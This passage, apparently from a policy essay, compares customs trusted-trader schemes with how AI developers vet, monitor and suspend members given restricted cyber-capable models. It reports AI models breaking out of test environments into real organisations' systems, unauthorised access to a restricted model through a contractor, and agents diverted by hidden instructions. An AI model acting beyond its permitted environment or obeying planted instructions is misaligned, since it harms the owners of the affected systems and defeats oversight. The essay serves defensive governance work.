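The Act also requires CBP to review the minimum security criteria at least once a year and update them if necessary. Officials told GAO that the update in 2020 was the first since the scheme began in 2001. They said staff had reviewed the criteria for some industries since then, but they could not produce any record of this. A company could therefore have passed several revalidations against a standard written just after the September 2001 attacks. CBP also had not published a strategic plan for CTPAT since November 2004, so it lacked current targets that might have shown whether the scheme was getting worse.

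The Department of Homeland Security accepted GAO's recommendations and promised an annual plan that includes work on incidents. An AI developer could avoid the same gap by making one person responsible for reviewing the admission criteria on a fixed date and recording the result, even when nothing changes.

### Re-assessment in the EU

The EU set a new standard for trusted traders in the previous Union Customs Code, which took effect in May 2016. National authorities had until May 2019 to re-assess all 14,707 existing authorisations in full. The European Court of Auditors found that one of the five countries it visited had fully re-assessed only 40 percent of its authorisations.

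The deadline required about 4,900 re-assessments a year across the EU while new applications kept arriving. Valid authorisations rose from 15,564 in 2016 to 18,381 in 2019. One country's result is weak evidence of how the other member states coped, but it shows that a legal deadline alone did not get the work done there. Because the status has no end date, a company can keep it when customs misses a review. EU guidelines published by Spain's tax and customs agency, the Agencia Tributaria, stress periodic evaluation for this reason.

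If the number of authorisations stayed at its 2022 level, the new code's three-yearly reviews would mean about 6,070 reviews a year, roughly a quarter more than the pace needed to meet the 2019 deadline. This time the reviews will continue indefinitely, so countries that hire temporary staff for one round will fall behind in the next.

### Offences by branches abroad

The authority that granted a status is often not the one that discovers an offence. For example, a company with its head office in the Netherlands may have a branch in Spain, where Spanish customs officers deal with its cargo. The auditors found that the authority that had granted the status did not learn of offences by branches in other countries. They also found that national authorities did not consistently use the EU's shared IT system for authorised operators.

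EU rules require customs authorities to tell the granting authority without delay about relevant circumstances that arise after admission. For this to work, a Spanish officer who finds a false declaration by a local branch has to notice that the branch belongs to a company certified elsewhere, and then report the problem. A later re-assessment may not catch what goes unreported. Under the guidelines from the Agencia Tributaria, the authority in the branch's country typically decides whether a visit is needed. If it decides against one, the granting authority may finish its review without anyone having inspected the branch.

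The new code should make these reports less dependent on individual officers. Customs authorities will have to record the results of their checks in a shared EU Customs Data Hub and tell the new EU Customs Authority how they monitor members. But a country can restrict some data to its own authorities if disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The hub is due to open for e-commerce in July 2028 and for other trade by 2031, according to The Brussels Times.

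An AI developer can have the same problem when a customer has several accounts. The customer may hold one directly for its security team, another through a cloud provider and a third for a foreign subsidiary. If the developer suspends one account for misuse, the staff who oversee the others need to know. The developer should therefore keep a single record for each corporate group and link every account to it.

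### Trust along a supply chain

CTPAT's criteria also require members to screen their business partners, which the certifier may never see, and to keep monitoring them afterward. Some members must bring in outsiders too. Sea carriers, for example, must have third parties audit their security on high-risk routes at least five times a year.

This extends the certifier's reach, but each check depends on the one before it. CBP relies on an importer to choose a sound freight company, which in turn relies on its own subcontractors. Suppose each company in the chain has an independent 95 percent chance of being sound. The chance that all are sound is about 86 percent with three companies and 74 percent with six. A member also has a reason to be lenient, because dropping a cheap supplier costs it money. CBP's specialists review some companies in members' supply chains, and such visits are most useful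 where the member would lose most by finding a problem.

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts the other's certification of trusted traders. The European Court of Auditors found that the European Commission had reliable procedures for concluding these agreements but did not systematically follow up on how they worked afterwards. Checks made before signing could show only how the other side's scheme was working at that time.

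The EU and the United States agreed in May 2012 to recognise each other's trusted traders. By CBP's account, the American criteria had not changed since 2001, and they stayed the same for eight more years after the agreement. American customs, meanwhile, was recognising European companies when one EU country had missed most of its re-assessments. Neither fact proves that dangerous cargo got through, and EU countries rarely gave foreign members the promised benefits anyway. But each side was relying on supervision that had weakened, and had no regular check that would have revealed it.

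The new code allows recognition only if the EU considers the other country's criteria and obligations equivalent to its own. Its article on recognition sets no interval for rechecking this. A better agreement would require each side to report its overdue reviews every year and let the other inspect a few members.

### The EU's Trust and Check status

With the new Trust and Check status, the EU is trying to replace some occasional inspections with continuous access to data. The European Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the reform on 26 March 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). All the delegations in the Council voted for the text on 3 September (Council of the EU, 2026). Parliament then approved it (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back tighter customs rules with new fees and oversight*, 2026), and the regulation entered into force on 21 September. The status is too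 new to have produced any results.

Only importers, exporters and representatives who act in their own name for a client can apply. A trader must send customs near-real-time data on its goods and, where relevant, give customs access to its accounting and tracking systems and its customs, commercial and transport records. The preamble limits this access to what is "proportionate and strictly necessary". In return, customs checks the trader less often. The trader may also be able to supply some data after releasing the goods, and to calculate its duties periodically instead of for each shipment.

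The trader must report changes in its ownership, corporate structure, solvency or way of trading. If a change significantly affects the trader's status, customs must re-assess the trader and may suspend it in the meantime. Customs must suspend a trader involved in fraud. The EU Customs Authority can also investigate signs of non-compliance and recommend suspension or revocation. If the national authority does too little, the Commission can formally request suspension or revocation by a set deadline. The EU can therefore act when a national authority is too lenient, which the auditors found it could not do under the older AEO scheme.

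One criticism of the higher status is that it favours large firms, which are more likely to have the necessary software and staff. Smaller companies can still hold the ordinary AEO status. The code also requires customs to consider the circumstances of small and medium-sized firms when assessing them, and the Commission must publish guidelines to help these firms. These measures make it easier for a small firm to get some status, but they do not pay for the systems needed for the higher one, whose benefits include the periodic calculation of duties that business associations had long wanted.

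Open records are also limited because the data come from the trader's own systems. A dishonest trader can enter false information, which customs then receives in real time, so customs still needs site visits.

The code also sets out when a company's status covers work it does for somebody else (Council of the EU, 2026). A representative acting in its own name shares legal responsibility with the importer and can use its own Trust and Check status. If it acts only in the client's name, it counts as a Trust and Check trader only when the client has that status too. If the client doesn't, the representative gets the benefits of an ordinary AEO. The strongest benefits therefore go to work for which a trusted company is legally responsible.

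### Logs, and customers who want none kept

An AI developer starts with better information than customs because its own computers handle every request. A member cannot falsify the developer's log of those requests the way a trader could falsify its accounts. But the log does not show what the member does with an answer.

A useful log records the user, the model, the approved project and any safeguards that the developer lifted. When software flags a target outside the project, a reviewer reads the surrounding requests. If those don't explain the target, the reviewer asks the member for proof that the target's owner gave permission. Reviewers also need a random sample of unflagged use to find what the software misses.

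Some customers have good reasons to want no data kept. A testing firm may have promised its clients secrecy, and its requests may describe flaws that nobody has fixed. A thief who stole the developer's logs would learn about those flaws. There are several ways to deal with this:

| Arrangement | What the developer can investigate later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer keeps full logs for a fixed period | Everything the member asked and received | The logs are valuable to thieves and open to abuse by the developer's staff |
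| Software scans every request, and the developer keeps only what it flags | Flagged requests | An attack split into harmless-looking steps may leave too little to reconstruct |
| The member keeps the logs, and the developer can inspect them after an alert | Everything, if the member cooperates | The member could delete or alter the logs |
| Nobody keeps logs | Nothing | A missed warning cannot be corrected |

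The third arrangement is stronger if the developer keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short code computed from its contents. The fingerprint does not reveal what the member asked, but it will no longer match the record if someone alters it later. A missing record would count against the member.

For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer should keep full logs itself and limit who can read them. Customers who cannot accept this could use a lower tier. Anthropic already exempts some established customers from retention, but an exemption granted for an earlier purpose is not evidence that a customer is less likely to misuse a stronger model. Anthropic should give these customers a deadline to accept retention or one of the alternatives in the table.

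### Resellers, contractors and agents

Many organisations buy AI models through a cloud company, which may hold the customer's identity records, the logs or both. The developer could then see suspicious requests without knowing who sent them, and the cloud company, which knows the customer, might not recognise the danger. The contract between the two companies should specify who screens customers, who reviews alerts and who can cut off access at night or over a weekend. The cloud company should also attach a member number to each request so that the developer can recognise the same organisation across platforms.

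Products built on restricted models raise a similar issue. OpenAI lets approved partners build Daybreak into security products, whose users OpenAI may not have vetted. It would be reasonable to treat these partners as the EU treats representatives. The partner would use its own status and accept responsibility for what the product does, but its customers would not become members. If customers can give the model any instructions they like, the developer should vet them as it would any other applicant, because the product then gives them much the same access as membership.

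Contractors who work on a member's team should have logins that expire when their contracts do. If a contractor works for two members, each login should cover only one member's projects. Otherwise someone approved to test a bank's systems could use the bank's access for another client.

Members also use AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction. An agent can send thousands of requests in the time a person sends a few, and instructions hidden in a web page or file can divert it from its task. The developer should give each agent an identifier linked to a responsible human user and limit its permissions to those the task requires, which will often be fewer than the user has. An agent may also pass work to other agents, but it should not be able to extend its exemption from safeguards to them unless the member approved this in advance. The member also needs a quick way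 to stop every agent acting in its name.

### Accepting another developer's vetting

If developers accepted each other's vetting, members would not have to repeat the same paperwork, but developers would also accept each other's mistakes. Suppose five developers vet applicants independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly admitting a particular offender. If the offender applies to all five, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will admit them. Without mutual recognition, that usually gives the offender access to only one developer's models, whereas with it, a single approval gives access to all five developers' models.

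Sharing refusals reduces this risk. If the first developer's refusal stopped the offender from trying the others, the chance would fall back to 10 percent. But the next developer should respond to a refusal by asking why it was made and doing its own full review. An automatic ban across all five developers would be too harsh, since most refused applicants may be honest.

Sharing identity checks and security audits is safer than sharing final decisions, because the checks and audits describe only the applicant. Whether the applicant should get a particular capability depends on the model, so each developer should decide that itself. The agreement should require developers to report suspensions within a day and give the date of the last review. Each developer should also re-check a few of the other's members every year, the kind of follow-up the EU's agreements lacked.

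### When to re-assess a member

A new model can make an old approval unsafe even if the member has not changed. Suppose a member's access is worth $50,000 a year to defenders, the chance of misuse is 0.1 percent a year, and misuse would cause $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so access is worthwhile. If a new model raises the possible harm to $100 million, the expected harm rises to $100,000 a year. The developer should then withhold the new model from the member unless it also brings much larger benefits, or closer checks show that the member is less likely to misuse it.

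Re-assessing every member for every release would be excessive. Developers sometimes release models within weeks of each other, and reviewers would soon have a backlog like the one in the EU. The developer can test each model before release and re-assess members only if the new model can do a dangerous task that earlier models could not, or can do one much more reliably than they could.

OpenAI's separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber fits this rule. Anthropic's policy is to add new models to its cybersecurity tiers as they appear. This gets new tools to defenders sooner, but it is safe only if the limits on each tier keep the added danger small. Anthropic could keep automatic upgrades for modest improvements and require a new review for large ones.

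Changes in the member matter too, and the list of changes that Trust and Check traders must report is a good starting point:

| Change | What the developer should check | Access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| A new model can do a dangerous task that earlier ones could not | Whether the member needs that ability and can protect it | Earlier models only |
| A new model is slightly better at the same tasks | Nothing until the next scheduled review | The new model |
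| The member has a new owner | Owners, managers and the list of users | Existing projects, without the most dangerous capabilities |
| The member starts serving a new country or type of client | Who will benefit, and who could compel the member to share access | Existing clients only |
| Use rises sharply without explanation | Recent logs and the security of the account | The previous level of use |

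The main objection to re-assessing members is that it delays their access to a new model, which helps defenders most before attackers have something similar. Letting members keep their existing access reduces the harm from this delay. The developer can also start reviews before release, beginning with the members who protect the most people.

Scheduled reviews are still necessary because a member may not report a change. If the developer misses a review, the member should keep its ordinary access but lose the most dangerous capabilities after a short grace period. Honest members would then lose capabilities because of the developer's delay, but their complaints would give the developer a reason to hire more reviewers.

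### How many reviewers a tier needs

A developer can estimate its staffing by multiplying each task's frequency by the time it takes. The figures below are illustrative, for a tier with 2,000 member organisations:

| Task | Cases a year | Hours per case | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scheduled review per member | 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 |
| Alerts that need a human, at 20 per member | 40,000 | 0.5 | 20,000 |
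| Re-assessing a quarter of members for each of two major models | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Serious investigations, involving 2 percent of members | 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
| **Total** | | | **46,400** |

If a reviewer has 1,500 working hours a year after leave, training and meetings, the tier needs 31 reviewers, or about one for every 65 members. CTPAT has one employee for every 70, but the two jobs differ too much for the similarity to show that either ratio is right.

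The total depends heavily on the number of alerts. If members start using agents and alerts double, the work rises to 66,400 hours and the tier needs 45 reviewers. If the developer keeps only 31 reviewers and they deal with urgent work first, they will have about 100 hours left for scheduled reviews, which is enough for 10 of the 2,000 members.

The developer should therefore repeat the calculation before it opens a tier to more applicants or releases a major model. At the original workload, 200 more organisations would require about three more reviewers, and the developer should hire them before admitting the organisations.

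## Misuse by members and how certifiers responded

Certifiers find some failing members in time through scheduled reviews, but discover others only when officers find drugs in a container. The certifier must then establish who was at fault and decide whether the member can stay. For years, CBP seldom carried out the inquiry its own guidance required.

### Incidents involving CTPAT members

From fiscal year 2020 to fiscal year 2024, 480 CTPAT members were involved in about 2,200 security incidents, according to GAO's January 2026 audit. About half of the incidents were drug-related. Others involved counterfeit goods, weapons parts or people entering the country illegally. Members were involved in about 1 percent of all incidents in the cargo supply chain, but customs inspects their cargo less often, so this figure does not show how much smuggling occurs in their shipments.

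Of the 480 members involved in incidents, 320 were involved in one and 160 in more than one. The 160 were involved in at least 1,880 incidents, or 85 percent of the total, because the other 320 can account for at most 320. About 4 percent of all members had an incident in those five years, but a third of those had more than one, so a first incident is a good reason to look closely at a member.

The number of incidents also depends on what a company does:

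| Type of member | Members involved in incidents | Incidents | Incidents per member involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air carriers | 31 | 888 | 29 |
| Sea carriers | 34 | 654 | 19 |
| Rail carriers | 22 | 208 | 9 |
| Highway carriers, Canadian border | 71 | 240 | 3 |
| Customs brokers | 153 | 331 | 2 |
| Importers | 49 | 61 | 1 |
| Highway carriers, Mexican border | 58 | 66 | 1 |

An airline carries cargo for many customers, so it will turn up in many incidents even if its staff are honest. CBP may also log every member connected with a seizure before it has worked out which one was to blame. A long list of incidents is a reason to investigate an airline, but not proof that it did anything wrong.

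The yearly figures are hard to compare. Recorded incidents involving members roughly quadrupled between fiscal years 2023 and 2024. CBP officials told GAO that they had started around that time to record small trademark violations and chemicals used to make fentanyl. The breakdown by type fits this explanation, since drug incidents fell from 200 to 99 while intellectual property incidents rose from none to 374.

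The total of 2,200 is an estimate. Headquarters staff copied details by hand from CBP's seizure records into a spreadsheet, and 39 percent of the entries did not describe the goods seized. Some incidents appeared more than once, and the spreadsheet left out those that field offices had found or members had reported themselves. Those incidents were recorded in a separate system, as written notes that nobody systematically analysed.

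### How CBP responded

CBP's guidance required a post-incident analysis of every incident involving a member. Staff completed 35 in five years, fewer than 2 per 100 incidents. Officials said that staff did them only when the programme's leaders asked, and that the guidance was out of date. Before deciding whether a case needed an analysis, staff asked the member involved for more information.

GAO examined the files of five members chosen at random. In eight incidents, staff had recorded that they would not investigate, gave no explanation and left the member in place. One of these members was an air carrier involved in a seizure of prescription medication in September 2021. The carrier's later record was as follows:

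| Period | Carrier's status | Further incidents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to October 2023 | Member | 37 |
| October 2023 to April 2024 | Suspended | 3 |
| April 2024 to the end of September 2024 | Reinstated | 76 |

One of the 76 incidents happened on the day CBP reinstated the carrier. According to the available records, CBP took no further action against the carrier that fiscal year.

The carrier averaged about one and a half incidents a month before its suspension and at least 12 a month afterwards. CBP began recording incidents more widely at about the same time, which may account for some of the increase. The shipment found on the day of reinstatement may have been on its way before CBP made the decision. Neither possibility explains why CBP acted only after 37 incidents, or why 76 more led to no recorded action.

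It is unclear how often CBP punished members. GAO reports that CBP suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members, or 35 percent, but warns that the data are unreliable. Elsewhere in the audit, GAO gives 166 as the number of suspension and removal records, 30 of which appeared to be duplicates. Excluding those would leave about 136 actions, and some companies may have received more than one. About 60 percent of the records were missing at least one entry, and in 24 cases CBP had removed a member over a security incident without recording the type of incident.

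Where the records gave a location, most of the actions concerned the southwest border. Yet highway carriers on the Mexican border were involved in only 66 incidents, compared with 888 for air carriers. This difference may be justified, since a truck loaded with drugs is more serious than a parcel of counterfeit shoes. Without written reasons, an auditor cannot tell whether CBP was responding to the danger or was simply stricter with small trucking companies than with airlines.

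CBP explained its restraint by saying that staff try to work with members to fix security faults before suspending or removing them, and judge each case on all the circumstances. This is sensible when a company has made a mistake, because a company that expects to lose its status over any incident will hide what it can. But staff can't help fix a problem until they know what caused the incident, and a member that keeps having incidents has not fixed the problem. CBP had no written criteria for when to stop helping a member and suspend it.

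CBP could probably have managed a smaller commitment. Analyzing only each member's first incident would have required 480 analyses over five years, or fewer than 100 a year, on top of about 2,750 revalidations. CBP could have added the most serious later incidents and still done far fewer analyses than the guidance required.

CBP has since rewritten its rules, and by May 2026 GAO had closed all six of its recommendations as implemented. CBP now has criteria for immediate suspension, partial suspension and removal, and a table that matches types of incident to enforcement actions. Staff also weigh aggravating and mitigating factors. Every quarter CBP will check a random sample of incident records, including incidents that field offices or members report. It has also written the annual work plan and five-year strategic plan that it lacked at the time of the audit.

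GAO closed the recommendations after seeing CBP's documents. They show that CBP has new rules, but not that staff follow them, and staff did not follow the old guidance. A better test will be how many incidents CBP analyses under the new rules and how soon it acts against members with several incidents.

### Dishonest members, insiders and stolen identities

A certifier needs to know how an incident happened because the remedy depends on it. The member may be dishonest, someone working for the member or the certifier may be corrupt or under threat, or an outsider may be using an honest member's identity.

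GAO's figures do not separate companies that smuggled from companies whose trucks or containers someone else used for smuggling. Traffickers can hide drugs in a legitimate shipment and remove them before the owner or customs sees them. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in its 2023 report on criminal networks in EU ports that criminals select containers that customs is less likely to inspect. Certified companies' containers fit that description, but the finding is about ports in general and does not show that traffickers targeted authorised economic operators.

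The evidence on insiders is more detailed, though it also concerns ports generally. *Corruption as a facilitator of drug trafficking in the port of Rotterdam* (Kassa and Costa, 2025) draws on court cases, earlier research and five interviews. It focuses on customs officers, who work for the certifier, and does not examine trusted traders.

In the best-known case, an officer who selected containers for inspection took bribes worth millions of euros. In return, the officer told traffickers where their containers were, explained how customs chose what to check, and marked some containers as cleared. A court sentenced the officer to 14 years in prison in 2017. Another official took a bribe for confidential information, including how customs screened the companies sending and receiving goods. Such information would help a trafficker set up a company that looked safe.

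Some insiders act under threat. The head of Rotterdam's seaport police described traffickers who offer an official money several times and then mention where the official's children go to school. Kassa and Costa think bribery and coercion often overlap, since someone who first helped for money may later be too frightened to stop. Criminal groups have also sent their own people through police or customs training. In one intercepted conversation, a trafficker encouraged a customs officer to return to the department that organised container checks and promised €1 million for each successful job.

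Kassa and Costa argue that tighter checks make insiders more valuable to traffickers. Customs now checks every container from Latin America, so a trafficker has more to gain from an officer who can clear one. This is plausible but hard to prove, because officials know only about the corruption they detect. Rovers and Moors, whom they cite, tested whether more effective enforcement bodies were more prone to corruption and could not firmly confirm it.

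An AI developer's reviewers are in a similar position to the officer who selected containers, because they can approve an applicant, relax a safeguard or close an alert. For the most dangerous capabilities, two people should have to agree to each of these steps, and software should assign cases at random so that a member cannot count on getting a particular reviewer. The developer should also check whether one reviewer keeps closing the same member's alerts.

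Corrupt Dutch customs officers have marked so many containers for inspection that their colleagues had no time to open the one with drugs in it. A member could similarly overwhelm a developer's reviewers by setting off hundreds of minor alerts. Reviewers should therefore check alerts in order of possible harm, and the developer should treat a sudden increase in minor alerts as suspicious in itself.

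The most serious allegation against an authorised insider concerns the 2001 anthrax letters. In 2010 the FBI and the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had prepared and sent them alone. Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines and was authorised to handle the bacterium. He died in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

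Investigators had used genetic tests to connect the spores in the letters with a flask in Ivins's charge. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the science in 2011 and found this connection weaker than the Justice Department had stated. It concluded that scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. This leaves the FBI's conclusion open to doubt but does not clear Ivins, because the FBI had other evidence.

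If the FBI was right, checks on the laboratory's identity, purpose and reputation would not have prevented the attack, since all three were genuine. Controls on individual use, such as a record of who removes material and a rule that nobody works with it alone, might have helped. The equivalent for AI is a log for each user and a second person's approval for the few requests that could do the most harm.

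Stolen identities call for different controls. Drivers need a reference code to collect a container from Rotterdam, and criminals have obtained these codes. A new system called the Chain of Trust is meant to ensure that only the authorised company can pick up a container by truck. One of Kassa and Costa's interviewees thought traffickers might be moving to rail in response, citing broken container seals found near the tracks. An AI developer that protects its main website with security keys should likewise expect thieves to try cloud platforms, partner products and contractors' accounts.

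### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented breach of a restricted AI model involved Claude Mythos Preview. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and on one person who asked not to be named.

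*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when the story appeared. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

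Better vetting of Project Glasswing's members would not have stopped this group, because the group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. A developer should give contractors only the access their work requires, as it would a member's staff, and test whether an outsider can reach a restricted model by any other path. It should also check all use of the model against the list of approved users every day, to spot use by anyone who is not on the list.

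The number of approved organisations also understates how many people could leak access. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, estimated that thousands of people at about 40 companies could probably use Mythos Preview, and called a leak "bound to happen". He also inferred that China must already have the model, but that was a guess, and the reported breach does not establish it.

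There are no well-documented cases of a vetted member deliberately using a restricted model to attack someone. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because the programmes are new and developers do not routinely announce when they remove a member.

Harm can also occur when nobody intends it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. One outside partner built all the tests. The partner and Anthropic meant the models to work in a simulation, but a setup error connected them to the internet. The models ran without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

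These were Anthropic's own evaluations, so they do not count as misuse by members. But a member with Red Team Access could make the same error while testing a client's system. The result would look like an attack to the owner of the system. Before deciding how to respond, the developer would have to find out whether the member had deliberately chosen the wrong target.

### When to suspend a member

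A developer should decide in advance which events lead to suspension. Otherwise reviewers will be tempted to give a familiar customer one more chance each time, as CBP did with the air carrier. The rules could look like this:

| Event | Immediate step | What the developer has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence that a member attacked a system without permission | Suspend all restricted access | Who gave the instructions, and who else is at risk |
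| Somebody outside the approved list used a member's login | Close that login and check the others | How the outsider got it, and what they received |
| A request went outside the approved project, and the member has not explained it within two working days | Suspend the capability involved | Whether the target's owner gave permission |
| A second incident with the same cause within a year | Move the member to a lower tier | Why the first remedy failed |
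| The member promptly reported its own mistake | Keep access unless the danger continues | Whether the remedy works |

The threshold for acting on minor incidents should depend on how many requests a member makes. Suppose one member has 10 minor incidents in 500,000 requests and another has five in 5,000. A fixed limit of eight incidents would catch only the first, even though the second has incidents 50 times as often. Repeated incidents with the same cause should lead to action even when the rate is low, so that large members aren't excused indefinitely. A single serious incident should lead to action whatever the member's size.

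The developer also has to decide whether to suspend someone before it knows the facts. Suspension is justified while it investigates if:

chance of guilt × harm possible during the investigation > chance of innocence × cost of suspending an honest member

Suppose a suspicious request has a 5 percent chance of being part of a real attack, and the investigation will take two weeks. If the member could do $2 million of harm in that time, the expected harm is $100,000. If suspension would cost an honest member $20,000, the expected cost is $19,000, so the developer should suspend. If the member could do only $100,000 of harm with the capability, the expected harm would be $5,000 and the member should keep access during the investigation.

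A developer can act on weaker suspicions if it suspends only part of a firm's access. For example, a security-testing firm that loses help with writing exploits but keeps help with analysing malicious software can continue much of its work. This might reduce the cost of suspension to an honest firm from $20,000 to $4,000.

A stolen login needs a narrower response. The member is a victim, and suspending the whole organisation could leave a hospital or bank without help while it is under attack. The developer should close the stolen login at once and let other staff continue after they confirm their identities. If the login was stolen because the member let its staff share it, the developer can treat the sharing as a separate breach of the rules.

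### Written reasons

Reviewers should write down their reasons whether or not they act. A short note would be enough, giving the facts, the rule that applied, the decision, the reviewer's name and a date to revisit the case. The air carrier's file recorded a decision not to investigate but not the reason, so the official who handled its next incident could not tell whether a colleague had cleared the carrier or had been too busy to investigate.

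The member should receive a version of the note that leaves out how the developer detected the problem. The member can then correct mistakes, for example by producing a client's permission that the reviewer had not seen. If the danger is urgent, the developer can suspend the member first and give its reasons within a day or two. Appeals can follow the same procedure as for refused applicants.

A more senior reviewer should also examine a random sample of decisions to take no action. Members will challenge suspensions they think are unfair, but nobody outside the developer is likely to challenge a decision to keep a dishonest member. CBP's quarterly checks could serve this purpose if they covered whether the decision was right as well as whether staff filled in the form.

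### Conditions for reinstatement

A suspended member should get its access back once it has removed the cause of the incident, however long that takes. The developer should establish what went wrong, agree on a remedy with the member and check for itself that the remedy works, rather than accept a promise to be more careful. If a former employee's login caused the problem, for example, the developer could ask for the list of current users and try the old login.

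Access can then return in stages. The member might first resume defensive work and wait 90 days for the capability involved in the incident, while reviewers examine a larger share of its requests. A new incident with the same cause during that period would automatically suspend the capability again. Under this rule, CBP would have had to reopen the air carrier's case within months.

In June 2026, access was restored in stages, although nobody had accused the members of misuse. A US export-control order had led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5, the more capable model, came back first, but only for people Anthropic had vetted.

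Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, kept the older Preview version during the interruption, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access. A developer that has to shut down a model can reduce the harm by deciding beforehand which earlier versions members may fall back on, and by applying the same rule to every member where the law allows.

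### Protecting members who report themselves

A member often knows about an incident before the certifier does. CTPAT requires members to start an internal investigation as soon as they learn of an incident, but its acting director told GAO that members did not often report incidents to CBP. CBP could not say how many such reports it received.

A member that thinks only of its own interest will report an incident if:

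penalty after reporting < chance of discovery × penalty if discovered

Suppose the developer has a 20 percent chance of discovering an incident and suspends members for ten months if they hid it. A member that stays silent then loses two months of access on average. If a member that reports itself loses three months, silence is the better choice. The developer could change this by cutting the penalty for reporting to a few weeks or by finding more incidents itself. Doubling the chance of discovery to 40 percent would raise the average loss from staying silent to four months.

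It is usually best not to penalize a member for an honest mistake that it reports quickly and completely. The developer may still have to close an account or withhold a capability until the danger has passed, but it should explain that this is a precaution. The protection should not cover deliberate attacks, false reports or members that come forward only after the developer has started asking questions, because a dishonest member could then use a report to escape punishment.

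Individual employees need protection too. A security tester may discover that a colleague is selling access, or may receive threats like those in Rotterdam, where officials risk violence if they refuse to help traffickers and prison if they give in. The developer should offer employees a confidential way to report either problem without going through their employer, and should not penalise anyone who asks for help before handing over access. Members should have to promise not to punish staff who make such reports.

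### Warning other developers

When a developer notifies others that it has suspended a member, it should identify the member and say when the incident happened, what kind of capability it involved and whether the misuse is suspected or confirmed. The others can then search their own logs. They do not need the member's confidential files or the details of an attack, which could cause further harm if the warning leaked.

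Some evidence suggests that news of one developer's incident helps others find their own. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the company then searched its test records, found three of the four break-ins and published them on 30 July. Those records already showed a problem Anthropic had not known about, and one of the incidents it found later dated from January.

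That first search covered about 141,000 records and missed the fourth incident. Anthropic found it in August, then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A warning based on an early investigation may also be incomplete, so the developer that sent it should send updates as it learns more.

Warnings can also harm innocent members. A developer that clears a member of suspicion should withdraw its warning within a day, and every developer that received the warning should correct its records. A member that has lost access elsewhere because of the warning should be able to see the reasons and reply to them.

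The owners of the targeted systems need to hear about an attack even sooner than other developers do, because they can fix the flaw or disconnect a machine during the investigation.

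## Conflicts of interest among certifiers

A certifier is captured when it drifts towards serving the interests of those it certifies, or its own commercial interest, instead of the public's. Capture makes a certifier lenient, as do understaffing and reasonable cooperation, and each of these causes calls for a different response.

An understaffed certifier misses problems because nobody has time to look for them. It is usually slow at everything, including the approvals that members want quickly, and hiring more people helps. A certifier that cooperates sensibly finds the problem, gives the member a deadline and checks the repair. In a captured certifier, staff find the problem and managers overrule them, or staff learn not to raise it. Hiring more people does little good there, because managers can overrule them too. Unlike the bribery in Rotterdam, capture does not require anyone to break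 the law. Officials may sincerely believe that whatever suits the companies they deal with every day is good for the public.

The best evidence of capture is therefore what a certifier did after somebody noticed a problem.

### Customs

Customs agencies always have a reason to be lenient, because they are responsible for both security and the smooth flow of trade. An extra inspection may improve security, but it slows trade. The World Customs Organization put both aims in the title of its SAFE Framework.

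Trusted-trader schemes are usually judged by their membership and the share of trade that members handle, which adds to the pressure on certifiers to be lenient. Both figures rise when a certifier admits a doubtful applicant and fall when it removes a bad member. For years, US Customs and Border Protection had no current security targets to consider alongside these figures.

There is little direct evidence of capture in customs, though some of CBP's conduct would fit it. CBP avoided checklists so as not to seem to be auditing its partners, helped applicants correct weak security profiles instead of rejecting them, and reinstated an air carrier that went on to have 76 more incidents. A shortage of staff and a belief in partnership could also explain all of this. GAO and the European Court of Auditors mainly criticised missing staff, rules and records, rather than managers who overruled specialists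 to please a member. CBP also rewrote its rules within months of GAO's latest audit, which would be surprising if its members controlled it.

### Boeing's delegated certification

Aviation provides better evidence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of an aircraft before airlines can fly it, and the law lets the agency delegate much of this work to people in the industry. It has done so for more than 50 years, because manufacturers' engineers know their products well and its own staff is limited.

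The most detailed account of how delegation worked at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board.

Under an older arrangement, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it set up Organization Designation Authorization, a programme that delegates work to a whole company. Boeing came to appoint, pay and supervise about 1,500 "authorized representatives", who acted for the FAA. Boeing managers stood between these representatives and the FAA's engineers, partly to reduce the inquiries the engineers received. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

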